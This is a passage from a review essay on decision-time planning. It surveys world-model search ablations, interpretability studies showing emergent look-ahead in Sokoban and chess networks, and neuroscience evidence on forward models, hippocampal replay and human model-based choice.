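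They then replaced the value network with random play inside the model and gave every action the same prior probability, so that the search relied on the model alone. This "free search" worked to some extent in the pole task and failed completely in the other two. When they restored the trained policy prior, search with the learned model improved on the policy in the pole and spacecraft tasks, though by much less than search with the true model did. In Breakout it never beat the policy.

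When the value network was included, the same agents scored substantially higher with search than without it in all three tasks. He et al. caution that the value network may account for some of the improvement.

MuZero's model may suit board games better than Atari games. *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024) decoded the hidden states of MuZero's rollouts back into observations and compared them with the actual observations. The errors grew with each step, but generally less in board games. This fits Hamrick and colleagues' results, in which Go was one of the two tasks that gained most from search at test time.

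### Planning with nothing to guide it

A perfect model doesn't guarantee good planning. Hamrick and colleagues replaced MuZero's selective search with breadth-first search, which expands every action in turn without using the policy. Performance fell sharply, even when the search used the real game instead of the learned model. The agent still had to use its value function to evaluate the positions where the search stopped, and that function was probably least accurate for positions that follow unusual moves.

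The same thing happens in robot control. Many recent planners start from actions suggested by a trained policy instead of random action sequences. The ablations in *Dream-MPC* (2026) include an agent that plans from 512 random candidates and one that follows its trained policy without planning. The two were about equal on one task, where planning scored 554 and the policy 564. The policy was clearly better on the other three, by 458 to 7, 1.00 to 0.70 and 2117 to 842. *Q-Guided Stein Variational Model Predictive Control via RL-informed Policy Prior* (2025) also reports that its planner never learned a reaching task from random proposals, but did learn it with proposals from a trained policy.

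So a weak policy leaves more room for improvement, but a very weak one can't guide the search towards it.

### Recent tests in robotics

*Second Thoughts* (2026) reports some of the clearest recent gains, on three precision tasks: assembling parts, taking them apart and inserting an object by hand. An agent whose planner controlled 97% of its actions reached a mean score of 0.53. DreamerV3, which acts on a policy trained in imagination, scored 0.05, and a newer relative, R2-Dreamer, scored 0.08. The planning agent itself scored 0.16 when its planner controlled only 47% of its actions, which is a better comparison because the other two agents differ from it in several ways. Removing a check that decides whether to accept the planner's action cut the score from 0.53 to 0.32. The planner's share of control probably also changed the experience the agent learned from, so some of the planner's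 benefit may again have come through training.

The quality of the model makes an even larger difference. *Pixels to Proofs* (2026) tested one planner with several models on Reacher, a task in which a simulated arm has to reach a target. The planner succeeded 83.5% of the time with the full model, but only 24.5% of the time with a model trained only to predict one step ahead. Good one-step predictions are evidently not enough when the planner chains them together.

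*World Reasoning Arena* directly tests planning with and without a world model. A general vision-language model proposes actions for a robot, a world model predicts the result of each, and the vision-language model picks one. In the baseline, the same vision-language model chooses without the predictions. The table gives the change in success rate in percentage points.

| World model | 15 household scenarios | 47 tabletop tasks |
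|---|---|---|
| PAN | +26.7 | +23.4 |
| V-JEPA 2 | −6.7 | +10.6 |
| Cosmos 1 | +6.7 | −2.1 |
| Cosmos 2 | 0 | +4.3 |

*World Reasoning Arena* comes from the team that built PAN, and its samples are small. In the household scenarios, PAN's gain was four cases out of 15, and V-JEPA 2's loss was one. The result for PAN is encouraging, but the other results are hard to distinguish from chance, except perhaps V-JEPA 2's on the tabletop. They do at least show that adding simulation doesn't reliably help.

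*V-JEPA 2* (2025) reports Meta's own robot test, which compared the V-JEPA 2 planner with Octo, a policy trained to imitate demonstrations, and with a planner based on the Cosmos video generator. Octo doesn't plan, but it also differs from V-JEPA 2 in its network and training, so the test can't settle whether simulation alone accounts for a difference in success.

### New situations and irreversible moves

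According to the argument from novelty, simulation should help most in situations that are new to the policy. Hamrick and colleagues trained agents on 5, 10 or 100 mazes in their small Pac-Man game and tested them on new ones. With the learned model, search improved scores very slightly up to 125 simulations per move, but scores fell sharply beyond that. Search helped more when it used the real game as the model, especially for agents trained on few mazes. Even then, scores levelled off well below what an agent could reach by training on the new mazes.

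Hamrick and colleagues conclude from this that the policy and value function misdirect the search if they don't generalize to new situations, and that the agent may not need the search if they do. But search could still help when a policy generalizes well enough to suggest three sensible actions but not to rank them. Their argument does explain why a good model alone helped so little in the new mazes. The experiment kept the old goal in those mazes, so it doesn't show whether simulation helps with goals an agent has never had.

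Simulation looks better in tests with robots and more general planners. *World Action Planner* (2026) compares planners that use a vision-language model to judge imagined outcomes. When an existing planner had accurate simulator rollouts and considered 16 candidates instead of 8, its success rate rose from 38.3% to 50% in new layouts and from 64% to 76% on novel tasks. The paper's new planner reached 82% and 78% with six candidates. These results show that comparing more futures, or choosing better ones to compare, can help in unfamiliar settings, but they don't include a test of the same agent without simulation.

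Little direct evidence supports simulating before irreversible steps. In Sokoban, the player can push boxes but not pull them, so pushing a box into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable. Yet search at test time helped only slightly, and the full agent already solved 97% of the puzzles. It had learned which pushes to avoid by training with search on puzzles of the same kind. Search helped a great deal in chess, where moves are also irreversible. None of these experiments varied only whether a move could be undone, so they can't show how much irreversibility matters by itself.

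### The cost of looking ahead

Planning time varies widely between models. The survey *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) reports that V-JEPA 2 needs only about 16 seconds to plan one robot action because it predicts compact encodings, while a planner that generates video needs about four minutes under comparable conditions. That delay may be acceptable for moving a cup across a table, but not for a task in which the world keeps changing while the robot plans.

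Smaller models plan much faster. *Fast-JEPA* (2026) reports planning times of about 10 to 17 milliseconds, compared with 72 to 197 milliseconds for a rival planner. Their success rates overlapped on three of the tasks. Much of the computation comes from the number of candidates. On one pushing task, the standard planners in *WA-JEPA* (2026) draw 300 action sequences and refine them 30 times, for a total of 9,000 sequences per plan. The paper's own system instead refines a single proposal from its policy.

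Planning for longer can improve decisions. In the Reacher experiment, a planner that took 426 milliseconds per step succeeded 83.5% of the time, while one that took 67 milliseconds succeeded 57% of the time with the same model. But *LeWAM* (2026) found that success on a pushing task stopped rising after five rounds of refinement, even though the time per plan kept growing, and that using more than eight candidates brought no consistent benefit.

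Distance to the goal is a harder limit. In *Skill-JEPA* (2026), planners guided a simulated four-legged robot through a maze. When they planned with raw motor commands, they reached some goals one cell away with all three world models, but at two cells they succeeded at most 1% of the time. When they chose among learned skills instead, they succeeded 71–90% of the time at one cell and still 3–11% at four. Skills make each step of the plan cover more ground, as Xing and colleagues proposed, but most plans still failed at four cells.

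## Whether networks learn to simulate without being built to

MuZero's search is separate from its network, so a programmer can switch it off. A network that has learned to look ahead within its own layers has no separate search to switch off, so researchers must first decide what would count as planning. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) set three conditions in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. The network must form plans, meaning sequences of possible future actions. It must evaluate them by predicting their consequences. The plans must also influence what the network does.

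Decision-time planning is usually defined as requiring an explicit world model, which a model-free agent lacks by definition. Bush and colleagues require only that the agent predict consequences, by any method, so a network could meet their conditions without producing a rollout in the strict sense.

### A network that plays Sokoban

Bush and colleagues studied DRC (deep repeated ConvLSTM), a network design that Guez, Mirza and colleagues at DeepMind introduced in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019). The network learns from reward alone. In Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, it has to get four boxes onto four targets.

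The version both teams used has three layers, each of which stores 32 numbers for every square on the board. To update a square, a layer combines the numbers at that square and its neighbours with the output of the layer below, using the same weights everywhere on the board. The network runs through all three layers three times before each move and carries its numbers over to the next move.

This design has no component for predicting the next board or comparing moves, yet the network solved 99% of test levels. In the same tests, an agent built to run 15-step rollouts of a learned model solved 84%, though its designers had reported 90% under somewhat different conditions.

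Guez and colleagues also made trained networks wait for up to ten steps before their first move in a level. The extra computation helped the networks solve about 5% more medium-difficulty levels. A network that only reacted to the board in a fixed way would gain nothing from seeing the same board again. But Guez and colleagues chose to judge planning by behaviour rather than mechanism, and a network might use the time to refine something other than a plan.

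### Reading the plan square by square

Bush and colleagues trained their own copy of the network and guessed that it would store its plans for each square at that square. For every square, they defined two facts about the future: the direction from which the player will next step onto it, and the direction in which the player will next push a box off it. Each has five possible values, the four directions and "never". They trained linear probes to read these facts from the 32 numbers at the square, so each probe had only 160 weights.

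These probes did far better than probes given only the board. Adding the eight neighbouring squares to a probe's input hardly helped, which suggests that the network stores each fact at the square it concerns. When Bush and colleagues drew the decoded directions as arrows, the arrows mostly formed paths from boxes to targets. Some plans had mistakes, such as a missing arrow, but the network usually corrected them later.

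The researchers could also watch the paths develop from one internal pass to the next. Paths grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, often several at once. In one level, the network first planned to push a box down into a corridor and along it to a target. That route can't work, because the box would block the corridor and the player couldn't reach the box's left side to push it along. A few passes later, the arrows showed a longer route that works.

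Such examples are the study's main evidence that the network evaluates its plans, and Bush and colleagues describe them as qualitative. A network that evaluates its plans should switch from a bad route to a good one, but the switch doesn't show what the network computed about the bad route. The evidence about thinking time is more systematic. The researchers made the agent stand still for five steps, or 15 internal passes, in 1,000 episodes. The decoded plans matched its later behaviour increasingly well over those passes, so extra time improves something that looks like a plan.

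The network's plans became readable at about the same stage of training as it began to solve more levels when given extra time. This alone is weak evidence that the two are connected, since many abilities improve early in training. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) reports that, in another network of this design, the benefit of extra time first appeared within the first 70 million training steps. The benefit then grew on hard levels and shrank on medium ones, perhaps because the network had learned to solve the medium ones without extra time.

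### Changing the plan

To test whether the agent acts on these plans, Bush and colleagues edited them. They built levels with a short route and a long route to the same result, where the agent normally takes the short one. Each probe has a vector for each value it can detect. They added the vector for "never" to the network's activity at squares on the short route, and the vector for the direction of the long route at its start. They counted an edit as successful if the agent then solved the level by the long route.

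They ran this test on two kinds of level, one in which the player could walk either of two routes and one in which a box had two routes to its target. There were 200 levels of each kind, made from 25 original designs in eight orientations. For comparison, they made the same edits with vectors from untrained random probes.

| Layer edited | Player takes long route | With random vectors | Box takes long route | With random vectors |
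|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The decoded facts therefore affect behaviour. In the examples that Bush and colleagues present, the decoded plans show that the network filled in the rest of the long route by itself after the edit placed an arrow at its start. This makes it less likely that the arrow simply pushed the agent that way, with no plan involved.

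### How the network extends a path

The probes show what the network stores but not how it computes the plan. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) traced much of the computation in the weights of a network of the same design. Its three layers have 96 *channels* in total, and each channel stores one number for every square of the board. The researchers inspected every channel by hand and found that 59 mark paths. For example, a high number at a square in a "box right" channel means that a box on that square will go right.

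The researchers then erased what particular channels had carried over from the previous step, so the network had to recompute them from the current board. Erasing the 59 path channels cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%, and erasing 37 path channels chosen at random cut it by 41.3%.

The weights that connect these channels extend the paths. Suppose a box stands on square 1 of a straight corridor and the target is square 9. The network starts by marking "right" on square 1, where the box is, and on square 8, the last square before the target. In an idealised version of the circuit, one set of weights copies each mark a square forwards and another copies it a square backwards. After one update, squares 1, 2, 7 and 8 carry marks. The path is complete after three updates, whereas extending it only forwards from the box would take seven.

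Other weights let a path turn a corner, but they are weaker, so a path normally goes straight until something stops it. Walls produce negative numbers, and the weights that extend a path also spread these numbers back along it. In one level, a path growing back from the target ran up a passage, turned and hit a wall. The negative numbers spread back towards the last junction and weakened the failed branch, and a different branch grew from that junction. When Taufeeque and colleagues forced the numbers at the wall to be positive, the network no longer made this correction and planned a route through the wall.

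If two good routes leave the same square, the channels for the two directions suppress each other until only the stronger is active. Cutting the connections between the two channels left both routes active.

The circuit also works, with two changes, on boards far larger than the 10 × 10 ones (walls included) on which the network trained. The network's longer paths tended to fade on large boards, so Taufeeque and colleagues made the path-extending weights 1.4 times as strong. They also replaced the output stage, which fits only the original board size, with a small probe. The modified network solved a 40 × 40 level. The team analysed one network in detail and found the same main parts in four others.

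### Whether marking a path counts as a rollout

The forward half of this process is much like a rollout. It takes a box's position and a direction, marks the next position, and applies the same weights to the result. Taufeeque and colleagues therefore say that the network has learned some components of a transition model, even though its training was model-free. The wall experiment is also close to the test needed to identify a rollout. It changed a predicted step in the middle of a plan, and the rest of the plan changed to match.

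But a state in Sokoban is the whole board. Each push moves both the player and the box, freeing one square and blocking another. A full rollout would produce a new board after each push and work out the next push from that board. The circuit marks all the steps of a route on one grid, and those marks don't show the whole board after, say, the third push. The half of the path that grows backwards from the target isn't a rollout in any usual sense, because it works out where a box would have to come from.

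The network keeps some track of order. If two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions, long-term channels store the later push until the earlier one is over, and then it moves to short-term channels. This separates "now" from "later", but a rollout would give each step its own place in the sequence.

The network also compares routes without adding up their predicted rewards. Each step slightly reduces the agent's reward, but the strength of a path in the network doesn't reflect its length. The network usually picks the shorter route because that route's two halves meet sooner and suppress the alternatives. Taufeeque and colleagues used this to make the agent take the longer of two routes.

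The network plans by Bush and colleagues' definition. It only partly meets the stricter standard of sandbox simulation, because it rolls out the positions of single boxes and not the state of the game. Most Sokoban levels may require no more than this, and it takes much less computation than predicting whole boards.

The network's design also helped. Its memory is a grid in the shape of the board, and each square is updated repeatedly from its neighbours, which suits a method that spreads marks across a map. When Guez and colleagues replaced this grid with an ordinary flat memory, the share of levels solved fell from 99% to 74%. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a different type of network and in an agent playing a small version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

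### Future moves in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero's policy network is a harder case, because chess is more complicated and the network has no internal loop. It processes a position once and gives every legal move a probability. The designers of the version that researchers have studied most trained it to match the results of searches by an earlier Leela, but not to reproduce the steps of those searches.

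Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, looked for signs that Leela's network computes future moves even though it wasn't built to. The network is a transformer with 15 layers that keeps separate activity for each of the 64 squares, so the researchers could look for a future move on the square where the piece would land. They used about 22,500 puzzles with one winning line that Leela solves but a smaller version of it doesn't.

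In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, a pawn captures it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. The rook's move is the third, counting both players' moves. If the network chooses the knight move by looking ahead, its activity at h4 should affect that choice.

To test this, Jenner and colleagues altered the position slightly, for instance by adding or removing a piece, so that the best move was no longer good. They ran the network on both positions and copied its activity at a single square from the altered run into the original run. They measured the effect as the fall in the log odds of the correct move, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the probability that the network gives it. Copying the activity at the third move's square in layer 10 reduced the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to take a move from 50% to 13%. For the most sensitive of the unrelated squares, the average reduction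 was 0.55, enough to take a move from 50% to about 37%.

Transformers move information between squares through components called attention heads. One head, the twelfth in layer 12, often carries information from the square of the third move to the square of the first, where it is used to choose the first move. When Jenner and colleagues cut that link, one number among about 1.5 million like it, the log odds of the correct move fell by over 1.5 in more than a tenth of the puzzles.

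Other heads connect squares according to how one type of piece moves. The researchers identified 22 for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. In the example, they would cut the rook heads' links out of h4, except the one to the square the rook comes from. The network could then still represent the rook's move but not what the rook would attack afterwards. In puzzles whose line continued beyond the third move, such cuts lowered the log odds of the correct first move by at least 1.5 in 60% of cases. Cutting the heads for other pieces had little effect.

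A simple probe given the first move's square identified the square of the third move with 92% accuracy. The same kind of probe reached only 15% on a copy of Leela with random weights.

### Longer lines and alternative moves

Jenner and colleagues tested only single lines of play and say they did not test whether Leela compares several. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the work to longer lines and to alternative lines. Probes could find the squares of the fifth and seventh moves, though accuracy fell with distance and was low for the seventh. Disturbing the square of the fifth move changed the choice of first move in most kinds of five-move puzzle, but the size of the effect varied widely.

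To study alternative lines, Cruz collected 609 positions in which Leela gives a probability of about one half to each of two first moves, which begin lines A and B. Disturbing the square of line B's third move often made the network more likely to play line A's first move, and vice versa.

So the network represents the continuations of both lines, and each affects the choice. But this does not show that the network compares their outcomes. The probabilities of all moves must add up to one, so anything that lowers the score for B automatically raises the probability of A. The network could therefore produce the same result by scoring each first move separately, without ever comparing the positions the two lines lead to.

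### Correct moves that the network doesn't play

A network can compute the right line and still play the wrong move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found this by applying Leela's output stage to the activity of earlier layers, which shows the move each layer would produce. In many puzzles, a middle or late layer gave the winning move but the final output did not. Using selection rules like those of Jenner and colleagues, they collected 8,648 such puzzles, compared with 23,601 that the network solved. They also required the network to find the rest of the winning line after being given the correct first move.

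The signs of look-ahead still appeared in these puzzles. The square of the third move had an unusually large effect, and cutting the single link in layer 12 again lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of cases. Probes found the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles.

The winning lines had something in common. In 87.3% of these puzzles the player has to sacrifice material, and in 68.3% the network chose a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that late layers favour safe play. To measure this, they took hand-written scores from an older version of the Stockfish engine for features such as king safety, and averaged the change that each legal move *m* would make to a score *c*:

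$$\Delta c_\ell=\sum_m \pi_\ell(m)\,[c(s'_m)-c(s)]$$

Here π_ℓ(*m*) is the probability that layer ℓ gives the move, *s* is the position and *s′_m* is the position after the move. Suppose a sacrifice lowers king safety by 40 points and a quiet move raises it by 10. If a layer gives the sacrifice a probability of 0.7 and the quiet move 0.3, the average change in king safety is −25. If a later layer gives them 0.2 and 0.8, the average is 0. In Leela, late layers shifted towards safety in a similar way.

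The researchers then calculated and applied a change to the network's activity in layer 13 so that it would put less weight on reducing the opponent's threats. With this change, the network solved 71.7% of the 8,648 puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, it solved 519 that it had failed before and failed 129 that it had solved before.

This is good evidence that a preference for safe moves affects the output. It is weaker evidence that the preference had been blocking solutions the network had already found, because with the same change the network also solved 34.4% of the general puzzles that no layer had solved before. Puzzle solutions tend to involve bold moves, so a network that plays more boldly should do better on them whether or not it had already found the answer.

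The network probably fails on these puzzles because such positions never came up in training, and a habit of safe play that works well in ordinary games carried over to positions where it loses. The training objective doesn't explain the failure. Sandmann and colleagues tested the puzzles with the search that Leela's training uses, and it gave an average of 93.1% of its visits to the correct move. The training target would therefore have been nearly right if the positions had come up.

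In 97.0% of these puzzles, Leela's value output is higher for the position after the correct move than for the position after the move the network chose. A program that simulated both moves and used this same network to compare the resulting positions would nearly always choose the correct one. Any look-ahead inside the policy network is therefore a less reliable way to choose between the moves than an explicit comparison of their outcomes.

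### Look-ahead or recognised patterns

Pattern recognition could also explain all the results on Leela. Strong players recognise typical attacks at a glance, and a network might do the same. It could have learned that a knight sacrifice on g6 works when a rook can reach h4 and the h-file will open. Because h4 is part of this pattern, activity there would predict the rook's move and affect the choice of the knight move, even though the network never computed the moves in sequence.

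Some versions of this explanation fail. The probe had low accuracy on a random network, so it didn't work out the third move from the position by itself. Simple patterns are also an unlikely explanation, because Jenner and colleagues kept only puzzles that a smaller Leela fails and chose alterations that hardly affected the smaller network's output. But the larger network could still be using complicated patterns that the smaller one hasn't learned, and high probe accuracy doesn't rule this out. In the Sokoban network, Taufeeque and colleagues found that earlier probes had given weight to channels that merely correlated with the plan, and that directly editing the path channels changed the agent's actions more reliably.

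The patching and link-cutting experiments show that the network uses information at the square of a future move, but a detector of complicated patterns would use it too. The experiment with piece-movement heads is harder to explain as pattern matching. No rook stands on h4 in the network's input position, yet the network's choice depends on links that carry what a rook there would attack. A pattern detector that works this out is predicting a consequence of a move, which differs little from a short look-ahead. The experiment still doesn't show that the network represents the whole position after the pawn has captured and the rook has moved.

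Cruz's results support both sides. He sorted puzzles by whether successive moves land on the same square. The head in layer 12 mattered most when the opponent captures on the square of the first move and the player then strikes elsewhere. When three moves went to three different squares, no head stood out. This looks like a mechanism for sacrifices, which are common in the data. In 83% of the puzzles that Jenner and colleagues used, the first two moves land on the same square, compared with 47% before filtering. But the head also responded to the same arrangement when it came two moves later in a line, which is easier to explain with one reusable mechanism than with a separate memory for every attack. Cruz concludes that he can't tell true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

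The rival explanation is much weaker for Sokoban. The network uses the same weights on every square, so it can't have stored a separate answer for each layout, and the circuit builds routes on boards 16 times the area of those in training. Taufeeque and colleagues could also predict the effect of changing a particular part. Nobody in these studies has traced Leela's computation in comparable detail, so the evidence that it looks ahead is indirect.

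Cruz suggests testing the chess network on slightly different rules, but a failure wouldn't prove that it had only recognised patterns. Even if its learned links between squares work through a line move by move, the network would probably keep to the old rules until it had trained on the new game, as in the earlier example of knights that can no longer jump.

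## Whether people and animals choose by mental simulation

Neuroscientists can record signals in an animal's brain about places it hasn't reached yet. As with the representation of a future move's square in Leela's network, such a signal might help produce a choice or merely accompany it. It might also serve a later purpose, such as learning. The clearest evidence that brains contain forward models comes from the control of movement, where the person or animal has usually already chosen the action.

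### Predicting the result of a movement

Signals from the eyes and skin take roughly a tenth of a second to influence a movement. In that time, a hand moving at one metre per second travels 10 centimetres. On the standard account, the brain makes up for the delay by sending a copy of each motor command to a forward model, which predicts where the limb will be and what the senses will report. It then corrects the prediction when the real report arrives:

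$$\hat x=\hat x_{\text{pred}}+K\,(y-\hat y_{\text{pred}})$$

Here *y* is the sensory report, ŷ_pred the predicted report and *K* the weight given to the difference between them. If the model predicts that the hand has moved 20 centimetres, the sensory report is 16 and *K* is 0.25, the estimate is 19.

In *An Internal Model for Sensorimotor Integration* (1995), Wolpert, Ghahramani and Jordan had eight people move one hand in the dark and then indicate where they thought it was. They overestimated how far it had moved, and the error grew for about a second and then shrank. A forward model that slightly overestimates the effect of a motor command would explain the growth, and sensory feedback would explain the later correction.

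The prediction also changes what people feel. In *Two Eyes for an Eye* (2003), Shergill, Bays and colleagues asked pairs of people to take turns pressing on each other's finger, each matching the force they had just felt. The force rose by an average of 38% per turn. The researchers proposed that the brain predicts the feel of its own push and subtracts part of it, so a person has to push harder to feel the same force. People matched forces far more accurately when they pressed using a joystick and a motor, for which they had no practised prediction.

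In these experiments, the forward model receives one command and predicts its result. The brain uses the prediction to track the limb, cancel a sensation or correct an error, not to compare possible actions. A fielder could therefore have an excellent forward model of his arm and still choose his throw with a trained policy.

### Sequences that run ahead of a rat

Evidence about choice comes mostly from the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory. Many of its neurons are *place cells*, which fire mainly when the animal is in a particular spot. By recording many of these cells at once, researchers can decode the animal's position from their firing alone. Sometimes the decoded position runs ahead of the real one. This happens during *theta sweeps*, which occur several times a second while the animal is active, and during *replay*, which comes in fast bursts during pauses and sleep.

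In *Neural Ensembles in CA3 Transiently Encode Paths Forward of the Animal at a Decision Point* (2007), Johnson and Redish reported that while a rat paused at a choice point, the decoded position swept down one arm of the maze and then the other. Rats often look back and forth during such pauses, and the psychologist Edward Tolman thought they were sampling the outcome of each option in memory. According to *The hippocampus and exploration*, he described how rats don't look back and forth while they are trying options at random, do it often while their performance improves, and stop once it reaches its maximum. Amortisation would produce the last change, because a rat with a reliable policy has less reason to simulate.

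Pfeiffer and Foster (2013), in *Hippocampal place cell sequences depict future paths to remembered goals*, gave rats a task that called for new routes across a two-metre-square arena with 36 wells. On each trial, a rat first searched for liquid chocolate in an unpredictable well, then could get more at a "home" well, which stayed the same all day but changed from day to day. The unpredictable wells never repeated in the first 19 trials of each day, so each of those trips home began from a new place. The researchers recorded up to 250 neurons at once in each of four rats.

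The 2,028 sequences lasted about a tenth of a second on average and covered between 40 and 199 centimetres. Sequences that began away from the home well ended there more often than at any other well. They matched the path the rat was about to take much better than the path it had just taken, even on the first 19 trials. When the rat was about to go somewhere other than home, the sequences matched the path there instead and represented home less.

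These sequences are close to rollouts. They start from the present position, pass through a series of later ones, and can connect a start and a goal that the rat has never connected before. But a sequence that follows a single path to the goal does not show that the rat is comparing paths. Pfeiffer and Foster also point out that their arena had no barriers, so it remains unknown whether such sequences can find the best route around an obstacle.

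### Sweeps towards a goal the rat can't walk to

Yu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Hippocampal theta sweeps indicate goal direction during navigation*, studied rats in a maze where the direct route was rarely available. The maze consists of 61 hexagonal platforms that can rise and fall. A rat waits on one platform for about ten seconds, not knowing which two neighbouring platforms will rise. When they do, it has to step onto one of them.

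In 137,651 theta sweeps from five rats, the decoded position tended to move towards the remembered goal, whichever way the rat was facing or moving. After the researchers adjusted for distance, the sweeps pointed to the goal more consistently before correct choices than before mistakes. The evidence for this difference is limited, because it comes from only five animals and the one-sided *p*-value was about 0.03.

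Yu and colleagues see the sweeps as a possible basis for flexible planning, but the sweeps seem to work more like a compass than like sandbox simulation. The rat produced them before it knew its options, and their direction didn't correlate with the direction it moved next. A rat that knows the direction of the goal can wait for the platforms to rise and step onto the one closer to that direction, without simulating either step.

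Another result does support simulation at the moment of choice. In older experiments reviewed in *The content of hippocampal “replay”*, Singer and colleagues found that once rats had learned a two-choice maze, replay just before the decision was more likely to show the correct path than the incorrect one.

### Planning the next move or training for later ones

Other recordings suggest that replay doesn't guide the next choice. Gillespie and colleagues (2021) designed a task to encourage replay before a choice from memory, and found that what the rats replayed was unrelated to what they then chose. The rats more often replayed places that had held rewards earlier and places they hadn't visited recently. In *Enhanced Reactivation of Remapping Place Cells during Aversive Learning*, where one arm of the maze gave shocks, nearly all replay happened at the reward site between trials, and very little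 at the choice point.

A rat that replays one arm and then chooses the other may still have chosen by simulation, because comparing two arms by simulation requires simulating the rejected one too. One rat in the shock experiment replayed the shock arm twice just before entering the choice arms, then chose the safe arm. Replay that matches the choice is also ambiguous, because if a rat has already decided to go home, its hippocampus may replay the route home without having helped with the decision.

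Mattar and Daw (2018), in *Prioritized memory access explains planning and hippocampal replay*, proposed that replay serves both purposes. In their theory, the best step to replay is the one that would most increase future reward by changing the animal's stored values:

$$\text{value of replaying a step}=\text{gain}\times\text{need}$$

*Gain* is how much better the animal would choose at that place after the update, and *need* is how often it expects to be there. In the maze from the start of this discussion, suppose the food in room A has dropped to 5 and the agent has already corrected the value of corridor L to 4. Replaying the step "S, left, L" would make it turn right for 6 instead of left for 4, a gain of 2. The replay is worth 20 if the agent expects to pass S ten more times, and nothing if it will never return there.

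Need is high for places just ahead of the animal, which favours forward sequences before a journey. Gain is high for the steps leading to a newly found reward, which favours backward sequences afterwards. *The hippocampus as a generative model* (Nalluru, Glitz and colleagues, 2026) describes the same pattern in recordings from rats. On this theory, replay seconds before a choice is the same operation as replay the night before. However, Mattar and Daw say they are working out which memories would be most useful to retrieve, not how a brain would find them.

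Nalluru and colleagues lean towards the training explanation. The best evidence for it comes from interventions. In *Offline generative network reconfiguration guides insight-like accelerated learning by assimilation into schema* (2026), researchers detected ripples, the brief electrical events that accompany replay, and disrupted them with a small pulse while four rats rested or slept after learning. This interfered with the rapid learning that such rats normally show. The rats weren't about to make a choice, so simulation at the moment of choice can't explain the effect.

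Replay may support planning in some situations and memory in others. Wimmer, Liu and colleagues (2023) measured replay in people in *Distinct replay signatures for prospective decision-making and memory preservation*. Before a choice, people replayed possible future paths more strongly when planning was more useful. After they learned the result, when they weren't about to act, they replayed paths they had recently visited less often. Gillespie and colleagues found a similar pattern in rats.

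### The two-step task

Psychologists can also infer from people's choices what they must have computed. The most widely used test is the two-step task, which Daw, Gershman and colleagues introduced in *Model-Based Influences on Humans' Choices and Striatal Prediction Errors* (2011). Seventeen people each completed 201 trials. On each trial, they first chose between two pictures. One picture led to, say, a pink pair of options 70% of the time and a blue pair 30% of the time, and the other picture had the reverse odds. They then chose an option from the pair they reached and either won money or didn't. Each option's chance of winning changed slowly, so people could win more by continuing to learn.

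The informative trials are those where a rare transition leads to a win. Suppose someone chooses the "pink" picture, reaches the blue pair through the rare transition and wins. An agent that only strengthens rewarded choices will pick the "pink" picture again. An agent that uses the transition probabilities will switch, because the other picture leads to the blue pair more often. If the blue pair is now worth 0.6 and the pink pair 0.4, the "pink" picture is worth 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.46, and the other is worth 0.54.

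People's choices fell between the model-free and model-based strategies. In a model that mixed the two, the median weight on the model-based strategy was about 0.39. Later researchers questioned whether people were really mixing them. In *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task* (2020), Feher da Silva and Hare gave people clearer instructions and found that nearly all the model-free influence disappeared. Some of the original participants may have been using an incorrect model of the task.

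Neither result shows that people ran rollouts. The transition probabilities in the task never change, so a successor representation would be enough.

### Changing the rewards or the transitions

Momennejad, Russek and colleagues designed an experiment to separate these possibilities, in *The successor representation in human reinforcement learning* (2017). *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* notes that researchers had traditionally taken both of its conditions to measure model-based learning. In simplified form, it works like this:

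1. People learn two sequences. Picture 1 leads to 3 and then to 5, which is worth 10. Picture 2 leads to 4 and then to 6, which is worth 1.
2. They then see only the later parts, starting from pictures 3 and 4, with one change. In the *reward* condition, 5 and 6 swap their rewards. In the *transition* condition, the rewards stay put, but 3 now leads to 6 and 4 leads to 5.
3. They choose between starting at 1 and starting at 2, neither of which they have seen since the change.

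The right answer is now 2 in both conditions. As in the maze, a rollout finds it equally easily in both, and stored values don't lead to it in either. A successor representation gives the right answer only after the reward change, because after the transition change its row for picture 1 still predicts picture 5.

The 58 people in the first experiment adjusted more after reward changes than after transition changes. They still adjusted more after transition changes than in a control condition where nothing changed. Stored predictions alone can't explain the adjustment after transition changes, and rollouts alone don't predict that it would be smaller than the adjustment after reward changes. Momennejad and colleagues therefore suggest that people combine stored predictions with either rollouts or replay. They describe the reliance on stored predictions as "a subtler, more cognitive notion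 of habit".

The gap might also arise because people doubt that the world has changed after a transition change, rather than because they have stored the wrong thing. *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts* (2026), which uses a similar task, includes a simulated agent that is fully model-based but learns rewards at a rate of 0.9 and transitions at a rate of only 0.3. After a single experience of the change in the reward condition, such an agent would value picture 5 at 1.9 and picture 6 at 9.1, so it would switch. After a single experience in the transition condition, it would still give the old transition from 3 to 5 a probability of 0.7. It would value picture 1 at 7.3 and picture 2 at only 3.7, so it wouldn't switch until the second experience.

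Some of the adjustment happens before people have to choose. In *Offline replay supports planning in human reinforcement learning* (2018), Momennejad, Otto and colleagues scanned people's brains during a related task with changed rewards. Those who showed more signs of replay during rest periods were more likely to change their choices afterwards, as a Dyna agent would.

### How much people simulate

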